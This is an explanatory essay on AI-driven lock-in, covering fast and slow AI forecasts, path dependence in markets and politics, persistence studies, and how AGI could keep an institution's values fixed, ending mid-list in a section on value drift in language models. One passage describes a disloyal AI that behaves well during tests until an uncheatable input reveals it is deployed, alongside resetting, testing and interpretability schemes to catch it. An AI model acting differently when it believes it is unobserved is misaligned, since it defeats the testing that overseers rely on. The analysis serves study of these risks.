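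None of this refutes the century-in-a-decade argument, because the conservative scenario has no feedback loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse gave only roughly even odds that a loop in software alone would make progress accelerate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) formalizes the distinction with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. Progress can still be rapid below 1 if money and chips keep arriving from outside. The number can also pass 1 before progress visibly speeds up, so a steady trend is weak evidence that a loop has not begun.

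### Fast and slow forecasts

Forecasts about AI often seem to conflict because they are about different events. The term "recursive self-improvement" causes particular confusion. METR notes that some people use it for any feedback from AI into AI research, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or needs no humans.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic (May 2026) | An AI system that could build its own successor autonomously | 60% by the end of 2028 |
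| Metaculus, a forecasting site | The first general AI system, which must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and other tests, including robotics | Mid-2030 as of February 2025; October 2032 as of July 2026 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) | AI research effort equal to that of all human researchers | Likely within two decades, and fairly likely within years |
| Experts and superforecasters in a METR pilot study (August 2025) | A tripling, by 2029, of the growth rate of effective computing power | 20% (median expert); 8% (median superforecaster) |
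| Arvind Narayanan, computer scientist (2026) | AI's transformation of the economy | Decades |

Clark could be right about 2028 and Narayanan about the economy, because a company might automate its own research long before hospitals or courts had reorganised around AI. Clark describes his view as reluctant in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). His company gives him unusual access to evidence, but also an interest in people believing that its technology is powerful. The METR forecasts are more than a year old and predate most of the evidence above.

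### AI as normal technology

The main alternative view accepts that AI is powerful but denies that it will transform society quickly. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count even major technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal", and argue that AI will spread as those did, through slow changes in how people and organisations work.

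Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* lists the four steps in their account. Researchers invent methods, such as a new way to train models. Companies turn the methods into products. People and firms adopt the products. Finally, organisations, laws and norms change to use them well. Each step has its own speed limits. A better model can arrive overnight, but users still have to learn what it is good for, and firms have to redesign jobs around it. Changes to laws and institutions are slower still, because many people have to agree.

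The crucial claim is that better AI cannot remove most of these limits, because they lie outside the AI. In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. AI also enters an economy that earlier technology has already made efficient. It often speeds up tasks that are not bottlenecks, and regulation often protects the bottlenecks. In law and scientific research, rivals may use the gains to compete harder, with little benefit to anyone else.

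They apply the same reasoning to self-improvement. An AI that redesigned itself would still need things that better design cannot supply, so they do not expect it to become superintelligent that way. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

On this view, most of AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, so governments, firms and users have many chances to influence the result. This partly answers Garfinkel's worry that a gradual transition leaves few decisive moments, because a society that can make many small corrections may not need a decisive moment.

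Data on adoption mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan reported in the slides for *AI as Normal Technology* that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten saw no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) describes people adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

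These figures are limited because the usage data date from 2025 or earlier and much of the period the executives looked back on came before coding agents. Even so, a forecast of a few per cent at most is far below a technology explosion. In 2026, Narayanan still expected the effects to take "decades, not months or years", as he said in Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*.

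### The replies, and the part that people play

*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that although AI's effects may be gradual at first, it does not follow that AI is like earlier technologies such as electricity. A technology that can do research might spread slowly through offices for years and still produce something in a few laboratories that no earlier technology could.

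In *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, the decisive work happens in relative isolation inside one laboratory, as *Lab vs. Life* points out. The company that develops the AI is also its first customer, so most barriers to adoption disappear. OpenAI's spending on coding agents suggests that AI companies adopt their own tools within months. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that progress depends on feedback from real use, which an isolated laboratory doesn't get. Test results so far are consistent with both views, since agents do well on tasks with quick, checkable answers and poorly on open-ended research.

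The two camps also measure different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly count discoveries and inventions, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask when those change society. A century's worth of inventions could arrive in a decade even if most of them were adopted slowly. For lock-in, though, adoption across the whole economy may not matter much, because a government needs to adopt only a few technologies, such as surveillance and autonomous weapons, to gain a large advantage over its citizens or rivals.

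Both camps can also understate how people will respond before the technology arrives. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises scenarios in which humans gradually lose influence to AI. He argues that they extend current trends and leave out organised opposition to the slide towards catastrophe. He proposes instead that the mere expectation of powerful AI could cause a sudden break in social life, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank. His criticism applies to any forecast that extrapolates from a growth curve, including the "century in a decade" forecast. It is not aimed at Narayanan and Kapoor, who also reject the idea that technology alone determines its effects.

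There are early signs of such resistance. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But fear of AI could also bring change, for instance if a government seized emergency powers because it expected a rival to win the AI race. That could permanently change who holds power, even if the government's forecast was wrong.

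### What speed does to lock-in

Faster technological change could alter the course of history, not just its pace, because people do not think or negotiate faster when machines do research faster. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that he and the other participants would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours. Legislatures, courts and regulators work even more slowly, so a bad constitution or a careless grant of power could become established before anyone had time to discover the mistake.

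Faster growth also makes a head start worth more. If research effort grows by 4% a year, a country that is six months ahead has about 2% more research effort than its rival. If it grows fivefold a year, the same lead gives the country more than twice its rival's effort, and at 25-fold growth, five times as much. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a small technical lead could become a large gap in power, and that rapid change might give political elites a temporary surge of power that they could use to capture institutions. Interconnects already describes two or three laboratories consolidating into an oligopoly.

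Slow change gives people time to notice errors, but they can't always fix the ones they notice. Everyone who pays for air traffic control can see that its equipment is old, but it has stayed in use for decades because replacing it requires many parties to act together. AI that spread at the same pace could become just as hard to remove as contracts and regulations built up around it. A gradual transition would lower the risk that someone seizes control in a crisis, but it could still leave a society unable to undo arrangements that nobody would have chosen.

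## How early choices become hard to reverse

People often keep an arrangement that few of them would choose afresh, as with the old equipment in air traffic control. Four ordinary causes explain much of this, and none of them involves AI:

- A choice can become more attractive as more people make it, for instance because manufacturers learn to build the product better. Economists call this increasing returns.
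- People gain from making the same choice as others. As the economic history entry *Path Dependence* explains, a railway finds a track gauge more valuable when more of the lines it connects to use that gauge.
- Skills, machines and contracts fit the old choice, and replacing them costs money.
- Those who profit from an arrangement can spend some of the profit on defending it.

### From an urn to a market

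The simplest model of increasing returns is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. Each colour's expected final share always equals its current share. If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so red's expected final share rises from 50% to 67%. Drawing red first from an urn of 50 red and 50 blue balls raises red's expected final share to only about 50.5%.

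Early draws therefore matter far more than late ones, although every draw follows the same rule. The effect of the first draw never fades, and urns whose first draw was red will be 67% red on average, however long the drawing continues. In the simple urn, the share of red settles at a mixed level rather than a monopoly of one colour. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every level is equally likely, so the chance that either colour ends up with more than 90% of the balls is only one in five.

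For one colour to take over, each draw has to raise that colour's chances more strongly. Suppose the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls. After a first red draw, the chance of a second is four in five instead of two in three, and one colour eventually takes over. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, cites a general theorem by the economist Brian Arthur and two colleagues. It shows that if increasing returns have no upper limit, one colour's share approaches 100% with certainty, but nobody can tell in advance which colour.

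Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, replaced the balls with people who have preferences of their own. He had worked out the model in an earlier paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983). People arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half are of type R and naturally prefer A, while the other half are of type S and prefer B. Both types also gain from each earlier person who chose the same technology. Everyone takes whatever pays best at that moment and keeps it. With some made-up numbers, the payoffs might be:

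| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 9 + 2 for each earlier user of A | 2 for each earlier user of B |
| Type S | 2 for each earlier user of A | 9 + 2 for each earlier user of B |

At first everyone picks their favourite, so A's lead over B goes up or down by one at random, as if by coin toss. Once A leads by five, its extra users are worth 10 to a type S person, which outweighs that person's natural preference for B, worth 9. From then on everybody chooses A. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* derives the general condition that A's lead must exceed (b − a)/s, where b and a are the values of B and A to a type S person before anyone has adopted either, and s is the gain from each earlier user.

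With these numbers, an average of 25 people choose before all later buyers pick the same technology. If the first person happens to be of type R, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%. If A leads by three buyers, its chance is 80%.

Unlike the simple urn, Arthur's model has a point of no return. Beyond it, every newcomer chooses A, even though half would prefer B if the two technologies had equally many users. Late correction is expensive because the subsidy needed to reverse this grows with A's lead. Just after A reaches a lead of five, a subsidy to B worth slightly more than 1 would bring type S people back. A hundred buyers later, it would have to be worth more than 201. Arthur points out that a government trying to keep two such technologies in balance has little room for error, because a small subsidy achieves nothing and a large one may drive out the leader.

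Lock-in doesn't happen if each technology becomes less attractive as more people use it. People then switch to whichever is behind, and the market ends up evenly split whatever order users arrive in. Even increasing returns don't guarantee a monopoly, since both technologies can survive if the gains from extra users level off. Arthur also kept his model simple by assuming that nobody can wait, plan ahead or own a technology, and his critics objected to these assumptions.

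### The keyboard dispute

David's main example was QWERTY. Christopher Sholes rearranged his typewriter's keys to stop the typebars from jamming, and Remington took over manufacture in 1873. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and rivals without the jamming problem were already appearing. Some used a keyboard with DHIATENSOR in the home row, ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. But by the mid-1890s, the industry was settling on QWERTY.

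David thinks touch typing made the difference. It arrived in the late 1880s and was first developed on Remington's keyboard. A typist's skill was useful only on a matching machine, and a QWERTY office became cheaper to run as more typists learned QWERTY. Manufacturers adapted to the typists because they could change their keys cheaply, while typists found it hard to relearn. David concluded that the market had standardised on "the wrong system". As evidence, he cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on a rival keyboard, patented in 1932 by August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey, paid for itself within ten days.

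Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. According to a summary of the case against Dvorak on Yarchive, Dvorak, then the Navy's chief expert on time and motion, oversaw the Navy study himself, and later research found little advantage in his keyboard. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) adds that QWERTY was about as good a solution as its designers could have found to the problem they faced in 1873. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran experiments with laboratory markets and found no case in which buyers stayed with an inferior product. However, laboratory buyers have not spent years learning to type, so the experiments are weak evidence about choices with high switching costs.

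The most useful result of the dispute is a distinction that Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, drew between three degrees of path dependence. They illustrated it with possible stories about the victory of VHS over Betamax in home video:

- In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. The two formats might have been equally good, and chance picked VHS.
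- In second-degree path dependence, people come to regret the choice, but nobody could have known better when they made it. Betamax might have turned out to be superior only after VHS had won.
- In third-degree path dependence, people could have avoided the mistake, or could still correct it at a cost worth paying. Most buyers might have preferred Betamax but bought VHS because they didn't know that others felt the same way.

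Only avoidable mistakes conflict with standard economics, and Liebowitz and Margolis think these are rare because whoever spots one can profit from it. In an example they take from Arthur, A gives the first user a payoff of 10 and B gives only 4, but B gives everyone a higher payoff than A once more than thirty people use it. Users who look only at the next payoff will all choose A. But suppose A and B are factory sites, each with an owner. If both owners expect a hundred firms, A's owner can afford to spend up to 1,450 on attracting them and B's owner up to 2,090, so B's owner can pay the first firms to come and the better site wins.

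The history of video recorders also counts against the simple story of lock-in, in which an early lead is enough for a product to win. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS outsold it within months of arriving in 1977 because VHS tapes could record for longer.

These criticisms weaken claims about the long-term future less than they weaken David's claims about markets. Lock-in, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use the term, does not require an avoidable mistake. If a society chose a constitution in good faith and its descendants found it terrible but too hard to replace, Liebowitz and Margolis would call this second-degree path dependence and see no inefficiency, even though the outcome could be a disaster. Their remedy also requires an owner who profits when people switch to something better, and nobody owns the alternative to a constitution.

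### Why politics may be more prone to it

Margolis and Liebowitz (1998), in *Path Dependence*, limited their conclusion to private markets and conceded that in other settings "less is known". The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that increasing returns are especially common in politics and that the forces that correct mistakes are weaker there.

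Political change depends on coordination even more than the choice of a keyboard does, because a voter who wants a different electoral system gets nothing by acting alone. People who win power can use it to rewrite the rules in their favour, which helps them win again. Politicians usually think ahead only to the next election, while the benefits of reform may take decades to arrive. Learning from experience is also hard, because a policy's effects are difficult to separate from those of other events. And the founders of institutions often make them hard to change in order to bind their successors.

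State pensions are a good example of an early choice that becomes hard to reverse. In most schemes, today's workers pay for today's pensioners. Replacing such a scheme with private savings would force one generation of workers to pay twice, once for their parents' pensions and once for their own. Pensioners, and workers who have already paid in for decades, would also vote against losing what the state had promised them. A government could have chosen private savings fairly easily before the scheme began, but thirty years later the same choice would be very expensive.

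David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, gives two further reasons why organisations keep their early form. People rely on shared experience to predict what others will do, which lets them coordinate without anyone in charge. Organisations also need common codes and channels for passing on information, and, like machinery, these are durable. For example, a new court could write better procedures, but every lawyer would have to learn them.

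If institutions are this hard to change in normal times, the periods when they can change matter a great deal. Political scientists call these periods critical junctures. Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen's *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007) defines them as relatively short periods in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. The old institutions may still happen to survive a juncture unchanged.

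The idea is easy to misuse in hindsight. A historian who starts from a lasting institution and works backwards will always find some decisive moment, and will miss the crises that seemed just as decisive but had no lasting effect. Even though choices matter more at such moments, we need evidence from long stretches of history to know how long their effects will last.

### Evidence from centuries of history

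Since about 2000, economists have published many "persistence studies", which test whether places that differed centuries ago still differ today. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), Melissa Dell examined the mita, a Spanish system of forced labour that operated from 1573 to 1812. Districts inside its boundary had to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Dell compared them with otherwise similar districts just outside and found that household consumption inside the old boundary is about 25% lower today, and the share of children with stunted growth is about six percentage points higher.

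During the Black Death of 1348–50, people in many German towns blamed the Jews for the plague and murdered them. *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), by Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, compares these towns with others that had Jewish communities but no recorded massacre. Towns with medieval pogroms were several times as likely to see attacks on Jews in the 1920s and gave more votes to the Nazi party. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration, which suggests that even a pattern that lasts 600 years depends on how open a place is to outsiders.

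In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Kelly (2019) argued that geography alone can produce the high t statistics that make results like these look very strong. A t statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. Economists count a value above about two as significant, and persistence studies often report values of four or five.

Rich towns tend to be near other rich towns, and medieval heresy trials would cluster in the same way. When two things are both clustered, they will often be correlated, positively or negatively, purely by chance. The usual test treats every town as fresh evidence, although we could learn much of the same information from its neighbours. Kelly simulated this with pairs of unrelated random maps, each with 200 places. When places resembled each other up to about a third of the way across the map, nearly half of the comparisons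 gave a t statistic above 2. If the test worked properly, about one in twenty would.

Kelly checked 27 persistence studies from leading journals and found that only about a quarter of the results held up. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly reports that estimated effects across 25 studies typically fell by more than half after basic corrections for geography.

The results were worse than in the 2019 check when Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, tested versions of the studies with the full set of adjustments for other differences between places. Of 30 studies, only two had an effect significant at the 5% level, and two more passed at 10%. In two thirds of the studies, the effect ran in the opposite direction in at least one part of the map. These tests answer a possible objection that the 2019 check was unfair because Kelly tested each study's simplest comparison,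 before those adjustments.

A better defence of persistence research is that a single t statistic is not the only evidence. Dell used colonial and later records to trace how the forced labour system could still matter through its effects on who owned land and where the state built roads. She also compared districts near a boundary, which reduces the influence of broad regional differences but doesn't remove the problem that neighbours resemble each other. Kelly and Conley stress that they have not disproved any particular study, since an effect can be real even when the data are too poor to measure it. They conclude that the legacies of history may be overwhelming or trivial and "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

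The statistical evidence that events commonly have large effects lasting centuries is much weaker than it seemed around 2015. Some effects clearly do last that long, such as those on languages, religions and borders. It is less clear how often this happens, and whether such effects make life predictably better or worse.

### Molten glass

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compares civilisation to molten glass. A glassblower can give hot glass many shapes, but the glass becomes much harder to change as it cools. He thinks many cultures and institutions are malleable early on and later become rigid, and he worries that civilisation as a whole could do the same.

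The urn gets harder to change over time, since each new ball makes the next one matter less. The US Constitution partly fits this pattern. Americans ratified ten amendments in 1791 and two more by 1804, then none for the next 61 years. But the Civil War led to three amendments in five years, including the one that abolished slavery, and Americans ratified another four between 1913 and 1920. More than once, the Constitution became hard to change and then easier again. Unlike the urn, real institutions face outside disturbances such as wars, inventions and new generations with different ideas.

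MacAskill accepts that civilisation has been in constant flux so far, but argues in his Forethought essay that flux can end, as when a roulette ball bounces unpredictably and then settles in one slot. The analogy shows that past change doesn't rule out future stability, but it gives no reason to expect stability. A roulette ball settles because friction slows it, so the comparison holds only if something would similarly slow the causes of social change.

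Switching costs and vested interests can explain why an arrangement outlives its purpose by decades or centuries, but not how it could survive a million years of attempts to change it, which is the scale that lock-in requires. Suppose that an institution has a 10% chance of collapsing in any given century, which would make it sturdier than most governments. Its chance of surviving a thousand years is about one in three, and its chance of surviving a million years is less than one in 10^450. For even odds of lasting a million years, the risk would have to fall to about 0.007% per century, and no historical record is long enough to show that any institution has a risk that low.

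MacAskill's argument depends on new technology for this reason. He sees one way ordinary persistence could still matter for the very long term. The liberal values in the US Constitution have survived for about 250 years, in modified form. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and the new order includes AGI-enforced institutions based on those values, the country's founders will have influenced the distant future. Ordinary persistence would have preserved the values only until AGI enforcement could take over.

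## How AI could keep values and goals fixed

Ordinary institutions collapse far too often to last a million years. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI could make an institution stable enough by removing the usual internal causes of change, such as vague records, disloyal staff and successors with other ideas. (Rivals, revolts and natural disasters are a separate problem.) The institution would have to record its values precisely, build agents that pursue them, and prevent drift, meaning unintended changes in those agents' values.

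### Recording values in a mind

Writing lets people pass on their values, but readers can't look up answers to questions that the writers did not foresee. Nobody can work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a moral dilemma created by a new technology, because they recorded too little of their views. Later readers have to fill the gaps, often with their own views.

A mind could respond to cases that a rule's authors did not foresee. Suppose the founders of a state ban weapons of mass destruction, and a century later somebody invents a device that makes a whole city infertile. It may be unclear from the text whether the ban covers the device. A mind that understood what the founders wanted to prevent could study the device and judge whether the ban should apply.

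Whole-brain emulation, a hypothetical technology for running a copy of a human brain on a computer, would let an institution preserve its founders' minds. Without it, the founders could train an AGI to uphold their values. The AGI would discuss edge cases with them at length and keep a large store of data about them to predict what they would have thought. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this could preserve many kinds of values, including democratic decision-making, reverence for a particular religion, and doing whatever a certain group of people would have wanted. They make an exception for some values, such as those that oppose lock-in itself.

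A stored mind is a computer file, and hardware sometimes corrupts files. The basic remedy is to keep several copies of each bit (a single 0 or 1) and use the majority value. Suppose each copy independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two copies are, which happens about 0.03% of the time. With five, it is wrong about 0.001% of the time. The last column of the table below adds a 0.1% chance of an error that all the copies share, perhaps because the original was faulty.

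| Copies | Chance of a wrong majority, independent errors only | With a 0.1% chance of a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.100% |

Extra copies can make the risk from independent errors very small, but no number of copies brings the total risk below 0.1%. An accident that damages every copy at once, such as a meteor hitting the only data centre, also limits how low the risk can go. An institution can reduce the risk of such accidents by keeping copies in distant places and replacing each one as soon as it is lost or damaged, though distance does not help if the original was faulty.

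In the discussion under *AGI and Lock-in* on the EA Forum, Trammell asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. Finnveden assumed that each bit has about a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day, and that once a day the computer resets all copies of a bit to the majority value. A bit stored only once would have a 0.4% chance of lasting the billion years. With three copies of each bit, the petabyte would probably still contain about a million errors. With five copies, it would have about a 99.99% chance of surviving intact.

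Repeating this arrangement at five separate sites would also protect it against local accidents and bring the total to 25 times the original storage. The calculation assumes that people or machines keep supplying electricity and replacing worn-out hardware.

Trammell wondered whether a civilisation that used 96% of its storage for redundancy would lose out to less careful competitors. Finnveden answered that it could protect only a few crucial files this heavily, such as the minds of its main decision-makers, which would take little extra storage.

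Errors could also build up as an AGI computes. The remedy is to split the computation into parts, run each part on several pieces of hardware, and pass on the most common result. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, a computation that takes w operations without error correction takes a number of operations proportional to w × log(w) with error correction. The overhead per operation therefore only doubles when the computation grows from a million operations to a trillion. The method requires digital computing, which almost all current AI systems use.

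Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in risks, accepts the storage argument and expects error correction to make future lock-ins more stable. Nobody in these exchanges has found a serious flaw in the argument. But it shows only that an institution could preserve a description of its values, and someone would still have to act on that description.

### Building agents that share the goal

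Human officials always want things besides their institution's goals, such as status or their own survival. AGI could replace them in every task the institution's survival depends on. Finnveden and his co-authors call an AI system aligned with a goal if it is good at pursuing that goal and fails only by accident. An institution can use backups to recover from such accidents, but a saboteur could try to destroy every backup at once.

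Developers don't yet know how to build AI systems that are reliably aligned in this sense. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that people who wanted a lasting order would face an easier problem than developers do now. Human-level AI would be enough, so they would not have to control anything much cleverer than themselves. If they already dominated the world, they could also forbid competing AI. Their own systems could then be slow and expensive, and engineers could spend years studying how a single system worked.

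The AGI's values would not have to match a ruler's exactly. If he expects each human heir to misunderstand him a little, he might choose one imperfect handover to an AGI over a hundred handovers between people.

Brain emulations would carry human goals over in great detail, but each copy of a person might pursue its own happiness and come into conflict with the others. Their goals would also drift, as people's do. The paper therefore concentrates on newly designed AGI.

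This argument concerns what people could do with enough time, which they might not have. One commenter saw a tension between the paper and the common worry that alignment is too hard to solve. Finnveden replied that many people with that worry agree the problem is solvable in principle and doubt only that developers will solve it in time. If developers fail, he and his co-authors expect AI systems with unintended goals to end up ruling the world, so ordinary politics would probably not continue then either.

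### How agents could change without any error

Error correction protects an AGI's values only against corrupted data. Its values could also change as it learns. Suppose an AGI enforces a ban on cruelty, and scientists then find strong evidence that insects feel pain. The AGI might start to treat pest control as a crime. Because it reached this view by reasoning from new evidence, with no data corrupted, error correction would preserve the change. Whether this counts as drift depends on what the founders would have said, and they may never have thought about insects.

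People's values change when they go hungry, grow old, come under social pressure or hear new arguments. Designers could build an AGI without hunger or ageing, and perhaps without the response to social pressure. Learning would be hard to leave out, because an AGI that learned nothing would soon be useless in a changing world. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests several ways to manage the risk that learning changes an AGI's values.

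The simplest way to keep an AI system's values and goals fixed is to reset it often. An AI that checks tax returns doesn't need to remember last year's, so the institution using it could restore it every night to a thoroughly tested state. Resetting an AI researcher is harder, because it may have to think about one topic for years. Copies of it that had spent much less time on the topic could supervise it and approve each new idea or design.

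For a new or very important decision, the institution could start a copy of the original AGI, which would have had no chance to drift. Someone would first have to explain the situation to it, and the explanation could sway its answer. The institution could therefore start several copies, brief them in different ways, let some of them advise on how to brief the rest, and have them all discuss the decision.

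It could also ask many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds to judge a question independently, and follow the majority. If a few have drifted at random, the others outvote them, much as a computer can correct a corrupted bit by comparing it with several intact copies. But if one misleading argument would persuade every system, adding more systems would not help.

Finally, the institution could keep testing its systems in simulated crises. The testers would be at least as capable as the system they were testing, so they should know which details might reveal that a situation was only a test. But they could not simulate some inputs, such as the prime factors of a very large number, which can be practically impossible to find but easy to check. A disloyal AI could behave well until it saw such factors, which would show that it was not in a test. The paper proposes supervising any system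 that receives such an input and reading its internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

Neural networks are difficult to interpret at present. Researchers at OpenAI needed a lot of work to understand a small part of one network in detail. Finnveden and his co-authors think that large numbers of AGIs could extend such work to whole networks, and that a determined institution would more likely than not develop AGI it could understand well. The values of the systems testing an AGI might also drift, because the testers would see the same arguments as the AGI. They suggest that a few unaffected testers could report the problem and have all the systems reset.

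### The price of stability

In the insect case, the original AGI and a more experienced version might disagree about pest control, with no way to tell which was right. A cautious institution could avoid the problem by keeping its AI systems from considering the question. But if it kept them from pursuing every line of thought that might change their values, it would stop philosophy altogether.

It could go further and stop technological and social change, so that its values never had to cover a situation nobody had foreseen. A stagnant society would have little trouble keeping its values, but it might never develop the technology to leave Earth, where complex life will probably die out within one to two billion years as the Sun changes.

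In a comment on *AGI and Lock-in*, Wei Dai doubted that an institution could reliably detect and block every line of reasoning that might lead its AI systems astray. Finnveden replied that it could assign a few AI systems to work on technology and forbid all of them from doing anything resembling ethics, though he added that this "seems like a bad idea". Wei Dai then questioned whether an institution could halt philosophy while still advancing technology, because new technologies often raise philosophical questions about how to use them safely. He also thought the expected loss of value from lock-in mattered more than its feasibility, for example if the only workable method would lose 99% of the future's potential value.

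Wei Dai's point about what founders would give up through lock-in is a good reason to think that thoughtful ones would avoid the most rigid kinds. It would not deter a ruler who cared only about keeping his own order in place, or one who did not realise what he was losing.

### The constitution and the treaty in practice

MacAskill's Forethought essay combines several of these techniques in its example of an AGI that enforces a constitution. The AGI might run the country itself, or it might act more like a supreme court, with robots serving as the police and army. The robots would obey the constitution, refer disputes and unclear cases to the AGI, and stop anyone from building robots loyal to something else. The rulers would store copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine its behavior) in many places, so that the original would always be available for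 checking later systems.

MacAskill compares consulting the original AGI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. Madison and Hamilton themselves disagreed about its meaning within a few years, when Hamilton proposed a national bank and Madison argued that Congress had no power to create one. A single stored AGI would avoid that kind of disagreement, but someone would still have to explain new inventions to it before it could rule on them. If it had from the start misunderstood the constitution it was meant to interpret, every later check would repeat the mistake.

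Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way only if each had proof that all of the other's military and police AI systems had the treaty as their goal. MacAskill thinks that advances in interpreting AI systems could make such proof possible in principle. He expects both sides to find some of these treaties attractive, because they would avoid the waste of war and economic conflict.

Two governments could make a treaty temporary by programming their systems to enforce it for, say, fifty years and then release both sides. A country could also lock in its own constitution without a treaty, but the constitution would last indefinitely only if the country went on to dominate the world or could permanently hold its share of power.

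### Designing successors and editing oneself

Regimes change partly because successors are never exactly like their predecessors. Formation Research gives the example of North Korea, where each new leader differed from the last in personality, health and competence despite great efforts to keep the regime the same. MacAskill expects that after AGI most new beings will be AI systems with preferences chosen by their makers, and that parents may also be able to choose the preferences of their biological children.

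A dictator who could design people to sincerely support him would not need to spy on the population. Such a regime would be hard to recognise as a dystopia, because its citizens would truthfully tell any survey that they were content.

Values could become fixed even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views, and MacAskill thinks moral progress may work in the same way. Parents who could choose their children's morals might end that progress, even with the best intentions. If the slaveholders of 1700 had been able to make that choice, their descendants might still see nothing wrong with slavery.

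People might also fix their own values. Today they have only clumsy ways to change their beliefs and desires, such as finding new friends or meditating. A digital person could in principle edit the code that stores a belief, and advances in neuroscience might eventually let biological people do something similar. A religious believer could make his faith immune to all evidence. A party member could prove her loyalty by making it irrevocable, and others might then feel pressure to do the same.

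Some of these changes would remove any wish to undo them, as when a person chooses to want to obey a certain teacher and to go on wanting it. For the long-term future, MacAskill worries about this mainly where the people who edit themselves will hold power for a very long time. Both designing successors and editing oneself would require far more precise control over a mind than anyone has today.

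### Whether goals separate from the rest of the mind

An AGI's goals would be much easier to keep stable if they were separate from its other knowledge. Jim Buhler, another commenter on *AGI and Lock-in*, suggested that lock-in would then be the default. Finnveden agreed that the institution could simply store the goals in an error-corrected file, and that most of the paper's discussion of drift would become irrelevant.

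But humans, the only general intelligence we know, seem to store their values in a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, which new experiences can alter. If AGI is similar, anything it learns might affect its goals. Finnveden mostly had this harder case in mind when he wrote the paper. He thinks an institution that couldn't isolate its systems' goals could still control the drift by resetting, consulting, outvoting and testing those systems.

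Today's language models resemble the harder case, because a single set of weights produces both their factual answers and their opinions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) traced how the opinions of small open models changed during the last stages of training. The study asked four models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and another AI system classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

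Developers often begin these stages with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. This fine-tuning quickly set the models' opinions. When one model was trained on real conversations between people and a chatbot, its share of neutral responses on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9% of the training. Training the same model on a set of artificial tasks barely changed that share but made the model more supportive of immigration.

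The next stage was preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. With a standard data set, it usually changed opinions much less, though one method still raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues found that the two answers in such pairs often express nearly the same values, so training on them does little to change the model's values. Preference training could reshape opinions when the two answers clearly differed in values.

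Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested whether more training can remove an opinion that a model has already learned. They used survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States give different answers. Eleven versions of one model learned to side with the Democrats to different degrees, from never to almost always. Each version then went through further training with various mixtures of the two parties' answers:

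- A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought every version back to an even balance when the new examples were roughly half and half.
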